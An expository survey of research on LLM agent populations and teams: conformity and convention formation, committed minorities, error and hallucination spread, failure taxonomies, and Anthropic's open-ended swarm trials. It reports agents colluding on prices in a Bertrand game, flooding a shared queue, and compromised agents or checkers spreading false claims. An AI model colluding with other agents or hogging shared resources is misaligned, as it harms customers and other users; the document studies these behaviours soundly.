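The experiment tested a narrow kind of interaction. Agents saw only counts and list positions, and they could not send messages, give reasons or revise a choice. All agents in a population ran on the same model. There was no correct answer, so moving away from the independent ranking was not necessarily a mistake. In a task where agents can check their work, evidence might reverse such a shift, as theories of informational cascades predict.

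The comparison with people is even less exact. People heard the music, decided how many songs to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. They were also much more likely than most models to pick songs near the top of a list, whatever the songs were. Some of the herding among people under strong influence may therefore come from list position. If so, the experiment understates how much more strongly the models responded to popularity than people did. A fair comparison would require people to do the lyrics task.

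### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents can also settle on a common choice without seeing any totals. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 agents play the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose from the same ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five rounds but did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded the agents for agreeing as a group.

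Populations of each of the four models tested still settled on a single letter, and for three of the models this happened by about the population's fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents took a similar number of rounds. A mathematical version of the game, in which agents follow simple fixed rules, closely matched how agreement grew. A forecaster could therefore predict that the group would agree and roughly when.

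It was harder to predict which letter would win. Every agent saw the letters in a new random order, so position gave no letter an advantage. Over 20 to 40 replicate runs per model, some letters won much more often than others, but none won every time. But when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, which agents with no history also overwhelmingly preferred, so testing a single agent was enough to predict the outcome.

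Such a test could fail with the ten-letter list, which did not include A. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no measurable preference before they played, but their populations still favoured particular letters. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction and 48.7% in its second, both statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and 56.3% in its third.

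The bias came from how the agent responded to its history. An agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. If it treated the two letters alike, swapping them in its history would make it choose Q 85% of the time, but it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, each agent met M more often in successful rounds, and agents almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

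The usual solo test misses this bias because an agent with an empty memory has no history to respond to. A tester could still detect the bias by giving a single agent each possible history and then simulating the population from the agent's answers, so the bias did not require a property that exists only in groups.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the conventions emerged from interaction. A model that has read about the well-known naming game in training may recognise the prompt and reproduce the expected consensus. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that recognising a game does not stop a model from following the prompt literally, and that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models. Barrie and Törnberg's objection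 is strongest against the claim that agents invent conventions as people do. It matters less for prediction, because a forecaster who knew that the game usually ends in agreement would still not know whether Q or M will win.

### Committed minorities

Once a population had agreed, its convention was usually stable. Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to change everyone's choice. In theoretical models, this critical mass ranges from 10% to 40% of the population, and in an earlier experiment with people it was about 25%.

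For language models, the critical mass ranged from 2%, which was a single committed agent in a population of 48, to 67%. It depended on the model and on which letter the population already used, since a letter that tended to win from a fresh start was harder to replace than one that tended to lose. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

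The range partly reflects differences between the tests. The 2% figure came from Llama 3 agents that remembered three rounds, while the other models were tested in groups of 24 agents that remembered five rounds. The experimenters also gave the minority limited time to change the convention, 30 rounds for most models, so a smaller minority might succeed if it kept going. Still, the human figure of 25% would be a poor guide to how many compromised agents a system could tolerate. An operator would have to measure the threshold for the particular model and convention, after which the direction of the change would be fairly predictable.

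### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether large groups of agents would agree on an arbitrary choice. *Science Advances* published a version in 2026 under the title *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent starts with one of two equally good opinions, assigned at random. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads a list of every other agent's current opinion and picks its own again.

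Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models tested, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ · [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how strongly an agent follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then joins the majority 69% of the time, which makes the majority grow. An agent with β = 0.5 does so only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

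The formula gives two thresholds for β. Near an even split, tanh(β*m*) is about β*m*, so β is the loop gain, and a small majority grows only if β is greater than 1. Complete agreement also requires dissent to be rare. In a unanimous group, an agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). If each of *N* agents chooses once, the expected number of dissenters is about *N*·e^(−2β), which falls below one when β is greater than (ln *N*)/2. This second threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Between the two thresholds, a group develops a majority but practically never becomes unanimous.

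In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so each model had a critical size, the largest at which agreement was practical. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with the number of agents up to the critical size and exponentially beyond it.

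The evidence is thinner for the largest groups. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agreed in none. But the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. The claim that these groups exceed human scale also relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo, 2026), a press release about the published paper, gives this number as 150 to 200. The experiment included no people, and maintaining relationships is a different task from reading a list of opinions.

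A forecaster who knew β and the group's size could predict whether the group would agree and roughly how long that would take. Because the agents have no memory, a tester could estimate β by showing one agent many lists with different majorities. If the group started evenly split, the forecaster could not predict which opinion would win, because the two opinions are equivalent.

Groups that fail to agree can therefore be easier to predict. When β is below 1, the variance of *m* is approximately 1/(*N*(1 − β)). In a group of 1,000 with β = 0.5, the share holding the first opinion then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the agents chose independently. With β = 4, the stronger majority force brings everyone to the same side, but which side is unpredictable, so the standard deviation is 50 points, as in the group that copied its first member.

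A result at one group size may not hold at another, so testing ten agents is a risky way to predict what a thousand will do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents in a coordination game and found that group size had a non-linear effect on collective bias, which differed between models. Even β does not always decline as groups grow. A later study by De Marzo and others found that it stayed steady or rose slightly in larger groups.

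### Conformity against a group's own bias

That later study, by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the arbitrary opinions with real ones. It used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "mandatory voting" and "voluntary voting". Models often favour one side of such a pair, so the formula needs a bias term, *h*:

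*P*(*m*) = ½ · {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

A positive *h* means that agents lean towards the first position when the group is evenly split. The question is whether a large enough majority for the second position can keep agents in it despite this lean.

Take β = 2 and *h* = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first position 69% of the time. If 90% of the group already holds the second position, however, it chooses the first only about 8% of the time, so the majority sustains itself. The tipping point is at about 72% support for the second position. A group that starts well above this stays with the second position, and one that starts well below it moves to the first. Near 72%, chance decides, and replicate runs end on both sides. If *h* is 0.3 instead, no majority for the second position lasts. In general, a majority can hold out against the bias if β is greater than 1 and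 *h* is smaller in size than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. Here artanh is the inverse of tanh.

De Marzo and colleagues had groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma groups chose renewable energy from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B groups always moved to self-identification on the first pair, so a forecast for one model could be wrong for another.

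To test the formula more widely, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten runs per pair with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs where this majority lasted from those where it collapsed. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of all pairs were in the region where such a majority could last, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the OpenAI model.

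They then added stubborn agents that never changed their position. Adding 35 to a group of 50 moved the group to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after they were removed. In the renewable energy case, adding 225 shifted the group only until they were removed. The formula also predicted how many stubborn agents were needed, and the observed tipping points clustered around its predictions. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to turn a group of 50 against its bias, but only two or three to bring it back. Similarly, in the naming game, it took a larger minority to replace a strong convention than a weak one. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small minority that posts more often than others could have the effect of a larger one.

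This is the most predictable population in these experiments. A forecaster who knew β, *h* and the starting split could predict the group's final position, except near a tipping point or when neither side had an advantage. Without the starting split, the forecaster could tell only that two lasting outcomes were possible. The forecaster would also need to know the group's past, because two groups with the same members and the same stubborn agents could hold opposite positions after different histories.

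De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles against its own usual preference, an outcome that need not be harmful. The agents also had little to weigh against the majority, since they read a list of short labels without arguments and had no memory even of their own last choice. A group that could discuss the positions might not follow the same curve.

De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, while Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher scores. One likely reason for the difference is that the opinion task gives agents little information except the majority, whereas the song task gives them lyrics to judge. De Marzo and colleagues also switched off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it. A capable model may follow a list of opinions more consistently when it has no other information,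 and rely on the list less when it has some. Running the same models on both tasks, with and without reasoning, would test this explanation.

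## Measurements of how errors spread in teams of agents

A team of agents that repairs a program or calculates a company's profit can get the answer wrong, unlike a group that picks a letter or a song. Experimenters can therefore count how often passing work between agents corrects a mistake and how often it leads to more.

### One wrong figure in three teams

Suppose a team of agents is writing a note on a company's finances, and one agent copies the revenue from the annual report as $12 million instead of $21 million. The company's costs are $9 million.

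In a chain, a second agent uses the figure to calculate the profit margin and a third writes the note. Neither has seen the annual report, so each can catch the mistake only if the result looks odd. If each has a 30% chance of noticing, both will miss it 49% of the time. The mistake also changes form. The note gives a margin of 25% instead of 57%, so searching it for "$12 million" won't reveal the mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence.

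In a star, a coordinator hands out work and combines the results. Suppose it has three workers, and each gets a figure wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the coordinator asks all three for the same figure and goes with the majority, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If it needs three different figures and asks each worker for one, at least one is wrong 49% of the time. The connections are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the coordinator divides the work.

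In a fully connected group, every agent reads the others' drafts and revises its own. Whether an error spreads depends on how often an agent with the wrong figure drops it and how often an agent with the right figure adopts the wrong one. If these chances are 60% and 10%, a group of three that starts with one mistaken agent will have 0.6 mistaken agents on average after one round. If they are 10% and 40%, it will have 1.7, and the error spreads as in the branching model. The correct figure travels along the same links, so cutting them also slows down corrections. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* includes a case where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

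### Amplification factors of 17 and 4

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In their "independent" team, agents work alone and the program joins their outputs end to end, without a vote or any comparison. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks it. Agents in a decentralised team debate until they reach a consensus, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct messages between workers. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, on four sets of tasks, and eight of them on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computation available than an agent working alone.

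The effect of teamwork depended greatly on the task. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised average success from 35% to 63%, because agents could study regulation, company filings and operations in parallel. On crafting objects in Minecraft, where the steps have to happen in order, a coordinator cut success from 57% to 28%. It created unnecessary tasks, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results ranged from 70% worse to 81% better.

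Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor for each kind of team. The highest, 17.2, is easy to misread. The table lists these factors beside the average success rates, and its third column gives each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Success | Failures relative to single agent | Reported amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
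| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 12.4% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 1.8% |

The single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could have failed even twice as often, and the 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves more generally that a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent if the agents work on separate parts, err independently, and any wrong part makes the result wrong. The three workers with a 20% error rate would fail 2.4 times as often as one worker.

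Kim and colleagues define the factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, and they estimated it from the number of tokens in execution traces (logs of what the agents wrote and did). This definition fits the independent team badly, because its agents exchanged no messages and had no coordination failures. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues attribute the same number to individual mistakes passing unchecked into the final output. That is plausible for a program that pastes three answers together, but they found that independent teams made only 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, far from a seventeenfold rise. Teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer on average.

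The study is poor evidence that communication multiplies errors. The only team that did not communicate had the largest error factor, and messages seem to have helped by letting agents check one another. But that team also had no way to choose between its answers. A fairer baseline would have taken a majority vote over the answers of agents working independently, which might have produced much of the improvement without any messages.

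The amplification factor was also a weak predictor of success, with no significant effect once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other features of each team (*p* = 0.66). They gave each kind of team the same value for every task, so the factor could hardly explain why a coordinator improved performance in finance but worsened it in Minecraft.

Centralised teams left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Hybrid teams made more numerical mistakes than single agents, at 26.4% against 21% to 24%, because rounding errors passed between agents. The study's most robust result is that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If that threshold still holds, teams of more capable models will have less to gain from checking one another's work.

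### Faulty members

A more direct way to study how errors spread is to introduce them deliberately. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this in six existing systems of two to five agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so it made mistakes the others were unlikely to notice, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines in each by default. The other agents were not told that anything was wrong.

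Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where messages go one way down a chain, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent is above the rest. The order was the same for both models and both ways of planting errors. Performance fell by 22.6% on writing code but only 4.7% on translation, plausibly because one wrong line can break a program, while a clumsy phrase rarely ruins a paragraph.

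*When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026) found that flat teams handled damaged messages much better than sequential teams or hierarchical teams, which have a manager. With damaged messages, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, sequential teams 3.3%, and hierarchical teams 3.2%. Of the tasks they could complete with intact messages, sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97% when messages were damaged. Flat teams failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the kind of damage.

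The two results are consistent if a second route to the same information protects a team. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, several agents worked on the same sub-task and the top agent saw all their versions, so it could reject a faulty one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the hierarchical team, like the chain, had only one path for the evidence it needed, while the flat team had an extra direct branch. That branch helped a great deal when it already held the required evidence, but a second branch provides no better evidence if it draws on the same damaged information as the first. The label "hierarchical" is therefore nearly useless for forecasting how a team will cope with an error unless the forecaster also knows which agents have independent access to the facts.

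A second route does little to reduce silent failures, which are failures the system doesn't detect. In the runs where *When Messages Go Wrong* could establish whether the system had detected each failure, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and sequential teams 94.6%. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat teams' failures and 18.6% of the sequential teams', so about 17% of these runs ended in a silent failure in the flat teams and about 18% in the sequential ones. Almost all of the benefit came from fewer detected failures, which an operator could have caught anyway.

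A coordinator can also spread an error. Xie and colleagues fitted their model of how false claims grow to teams whose agents were connected in different ways. In one version of the model, the fitted transmission strength was 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the fully connected mesh, and false claims saturated the star quickly. This is consistent with the low error counts for Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, because Xie and colleagues counted how many agents had taken up a planted claim, not how many final answers were wrong. A coordinator that checks what it receives stops errors from passing between the other agents, but one that accepts false claims passes them to the whole team.

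Planted errors sometimes improved the result, which a simple account of contagion cannot easily explain. In a debate system running on GPT-3.5, corrupting one debater's messages raised performance on a text-evaluation task by up to 12.1%. Perhaps an obvious mistake gives the other agents something to argue with and keeps them from agreeing too soon. But the task had only 80 questions, so the gain was ten answers at most, and Huang and colleagues selected it as the largest of many comparisons. With GPT-4o, the largest gain was 4.2%.

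### What failure labels can show

Experiments with planted errors don't show how often teams make such errors unprompted. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Six expert annotators read traces and defined 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the definitions to a larger collection, bringing the total to 1,642 labelled traces.

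The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

- **System design:** an agent departs from its task or role, repeats steps, or does not know when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** agents lose the thread of a conversation, drift off the task, fail to ask for clarification or ignore what another agent has told them.
- **Verification:** the team checks its work badly or not at all.

Misalignment between agents accounted for about 32% of the labelled failures. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8%, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%. The frameworks ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages are out of date, but the categories are still widely used.

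The labels don't isolate the failures that interaction causes, so the 32% could be too high or too low as an estimate of their share. If a vague role description leads two agents to do the same job, the annotator may record a design failure even though the problem arose between the agents. If a reviewing agent approves another agent's buggy work, the failure is labeled as verification, even though this is how an error spreads. The 32% also includes kinds of failure that a single agent can have, such as drifting off a task or failing to ask a question. Measuring what interaction adds would require applying the same labels to one agent working alone on the same tasks.

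A behavior that the scheme labels may not cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to its own agents' traces and compared successful runs with failed ones. Problems with verification strongly predicted failure, but repeated steps did not, since they occurred in more than half of both the successful and the failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash. Some repetition is probably a normal part of investigating a problem.

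Two taxonomies from October 2026 suggest that Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure types also covers only part of what goes wrong. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart on that list. The researchers inspected 50 of these failures individually and judged that 78% could not be expressed in the older scheme. Many failures in deployed systems evidently happen when developers build, connect and maintain the software, whereas the older scheme draws finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

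*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information, unlike Cemri and colleagues' teams, which shared a workspace. Some failures arise only in this setting, such as when one agent has a useful ability that the others never discover. What counts as a failure can also change, because an act that is loyal to one agent's owner may be a failure for another's. As agents from different organisations begin to deal with each other, percentages measured inside shared workspaces will become a worse guide to how teams fail.

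### Collective hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Jamshidi's study of how hallucinations pass between agents is one of the few experiments here that used 2026 models. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' answers between rounds. He arranged them in a ring, in a fully connected group, or in a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have most of the links.

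Much of the paper consists of assumptions. Jamshidi assumes that the hallucination rates in one round are a linear function of those in the previous round, plus noise, and that an agent's chance of adopting a claim follows a particular curve. His reproduction number is an average calculated from those assumed chances. The published algorithm also uses the same curve to set the probability that a neighbour's answer enters an agent's context. The finding that confident claims spread further is therefore partly built into the experiment.

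The measured hallucination rates offer little support for the idea that errors grow whenever agents talk. In runs without sabotage, the amplification factor (the hallucination rate in the last round divided by that in the first) was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. The rate rose only when Jamshidi attacked the group. The factor was 1.12 when two compromised agents made the same false claims, 1.28 when one agent planted false claims in the first round, and 1.45 when he corrupted the checker that was supposed to catch false claims. That last result fits the labelled traces, in which failed verification was associated with failed tasks.

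Under attack, errors spread least in the ring, which had a factor of 1.18 and an average cascade size of 2.1. The fully connected group had a factor of 1.37 and an average cascade size of 4.8, and the network with hubs had 1.45 and 5.6. The ring was also the most accurate of the three, so the extra links in the other two did more harm than good on these questions.

In Jamshidi's main comparison, the undefended team had a hallucination rate of 11.8%, slightly lower than the single agent's 13.1%, even though the team's errors grew by a factor of 1.34 over the five rounds. The 11.8% appears to be an average over all rounds. If the rate rose steadily, it would have gone from about 10% to 13.5%, starting below the single agent's rate and ending close to it. An operator might therefore get fewer hallucinations by stopping the discussion early.

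These numbers are not very reliable, however, because they come from Jamshidi's single-author preprint, whose tables sometimes disagree. For example, with the corrupted checker, the reported rate rises from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. That is a factor of 1.84 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 1.45. The broad pattern of little growth in clean runs and more under attack is more believable than any single figure.

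### Lower averages and wider spreads

Nearly all of these studies measure how well teams do on average, not how predictable they are. As with the 100 agents choosing between A and B, two teams can have the same average even if one scores close to it in every run and the other's tasks all rely on a single shared file, so that an early mistake in the file ruins all of them.

Making a team more robust to faults can make it harder to predict. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, sequential teams completed only about 3% of their tasks after a fault, so their failures were very easy to forecast. Flat teams succeeded about half the time, which made the outcome of any one run much harder to guess.

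The spreads that researchers publish often don't measure variation between repeated runs. Kim and colleagues measured changes in performance with a standard deviation of 37.5%, but this is mostly variation between kinds of task, and much of it is predictable. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, provided that it had seen other results from the same task set. It predicted success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task much less accurately. For two of the task sets they used only 20 tasks, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. That margin reflects the choice of tasks and gives little information about what would happen if the same team tried the same task again.

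Repeated runs are essential for some systems because training can produce a different team each time. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) examined "adaptive" systems, which learn from training data how their agents should be connected. Random variation in training can lead the same method to different topologies, so the researchers trained and tested each setting three times. Three runs can show that results differ but give only a rough idea of how much. Jamshidi repeated each configuration 100 times, and his instability score rose from 0.006 in clean runs to 0.081 with the corrupted checker, while average accuracy fell from 99% to 75%.

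Developers have described the same difficulty without measuring it. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, Anthropic reported that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how its subagents behaved. The lead agent splits a question into parts and writes instructions for the subagents that research them, so a different phrase in the instructions can send a subagent to different sources. The post reports engineers' experience rather than an experiment, and the models involved are old. Measuring the effect would require comparing the changes caused by one small edit to the lead agent's prompt with the ordinary variation between identical runs.

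## Laboratory trials of agents in open-ended shared environments

In most of the team experiments, researchers assigned roles and decided in advance what counted as an error. Open-ended trials leave more of this to the agents. Experimenters give them tools, a goal and hours or days to work, set few rules, and watch what happens. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but the runs are expensive and hard to repeat.

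In August 2026, Anthropic described a series of such trials with its Claude models. Some had a score and a fixed end, while in others the agents decided almost everything after the opening instruction.

### Swarms that search for bugs and build games

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could post to a shared forum, where the agents reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

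With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's advantage may therefore come more from its freedom to search anywhere than from its forum.

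Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Its members had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The independent agents' results would have been little help in predicting what the swarm would find. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since two swarms with the same instructions might also have found different flaws. Anderson compares the forum with the message board in the Hugging Face attack, where agents used exploits that other agents had shared.

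When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss does not spoil another's search. To make the agents depend on each other more, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions. In one set, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it listed the kinds of team to form. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

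The games were bad under all three sets of instructions. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had baffling interfaces, and were hard to learn. After seeing a few of the games, a forecaster could have predicted fairly safely that the others would be bad too, whatever the instructions.

How the agents worked together depended much more on the model. An agent that finishes a piece of code opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the code into the shared main version. If two agents have changed the same lines, one of them has to reconcile the changes. In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, often abandoning those that conflicted. The merged share fell steeply as these swarms grew, so a developer who had tested only 10 agents would have overestimated the share that 80 would merge. One likely reason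 for the fall is that the number of pairs of agents that can conflict rises much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 3,160 among 80.

Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because they stayed out of one another's files. Anthropic measured how much agents shared files with a code-sharing score. An agent's score is the average share of its files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while one that wrote half of every file it touched scores 0.5. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high score.

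Agents that keep to their own files are weakly coupled, so they avoid conflicts but lose some of the benefit of working on the same code. This pattern also changed between model generations, so a forecast based on Opus 4.6 would have been wrong for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's merge rates are averages over the three sets of instructions, so they don't show how much two swarms with identical settings differed.

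### Identical agents that make the same choice

In an early version of the game trial, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, so they had little chance to copy names from each other. Even so, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work that lets a programmer change code without disturbing anyone else, which doesn't work if several agents give their branches the same name.

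A writing workshop gives clearer evidence of a shared cause. Anthropic asked agents to write short stories and critique one another's work, without suggesting a subject. Several agents across different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not read each other's stories, so the title must have come from something they shared, presumably the model.

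A tester can forecast such coincidences from one agent, but only by measuring how often it chooses the same name across repeated runs. If an agent working alone chose "mvp-game-loop" 60% of the time, the tester would expect about 18 of 30 agents to choose it, give or take three. A tester who checked only whether the name was sensible would find nothing wrong. Even if each agent has only a 10% chance of choosing a particular name, there is an 82% chance that at least two of 30 will choose it.

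Letting agents talk to each other did not reliably make their behavior more varied. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating the paths of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, all the agents settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

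Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on Claude. It still expects many agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would.

### A crowded queue and matching prices

Similar choices do more harm when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

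The agents probably all chose this plan because they shared a model. It worked so badly because they were coupled, so each agent's requests crowded out the others'. An agent with the system to itself could have asked often without harm and gotten its jobs through quickly. Refusals may also have led agents to ask more often, causing more refusals in an amplifying loop. The totals from one run cannot show whether that happened or whether the agents asked too often from the start. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

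In another trial, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition in which buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public price board.

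Anthropic calls this collusion as well. Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition would also bring every seller to the same price, just above cost. The gap between the matched price and the wholesale price would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic does not report it for this version. The trial does show that agents still affect each other after a message channel is closed if they can see each other's prices.

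If every seller copies the going price, the loop gain is 1 and any common price can last. A forecaster would know that sellers will charge the same price, but would need the market's history to know what that price will be.

### Decisions with facts split among members

Psychologists study human groups with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the members together know enough to choose correctly but each member's own information favours the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between two houses. House A has three advantages, and every agent knows all of them. House B has four, but each agent knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. If all the advantages matter equally, B is the better choice, but each agent's own information favours A.

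Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, which the agents discussed and then voted on. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time when the agents ran on Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the evidence was not hard to weigh once collected. According to Anthropic, the groups failed as human groups do. Members never mentioned the facts that only they knew, or mentioned them but did not press them once the others had agreed.

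Discussion did not necessarily hurt the groups on the weaker models, even though they did worse than a coin toss. In the house example, four agents voting without discussion would all choose A, so a group that reaches B even a third of the time has benefited from talking. The solo baseline would be the same four agents, with the same facts, voting without discussion. The single agent with all the facts shows how well the group could do if its members shared everything they knew.

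These errors are also fairly predictable. Someone who knew which facts every member had, and which model the agents ran on, could usually have guessed the vote. This fits the theory of informational cascades, in which sharing reasons protects a group only if the decisive reasons reach the others.

Anthropic tested the opposite weakness by giving one agent unreliable sources. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see, relying on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might lie. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Because the scouts followed a script, this is a test of a single agent. It measures the probability that the agent adopts a false claim, which can be used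 to model how errors spread without running a group of agents.

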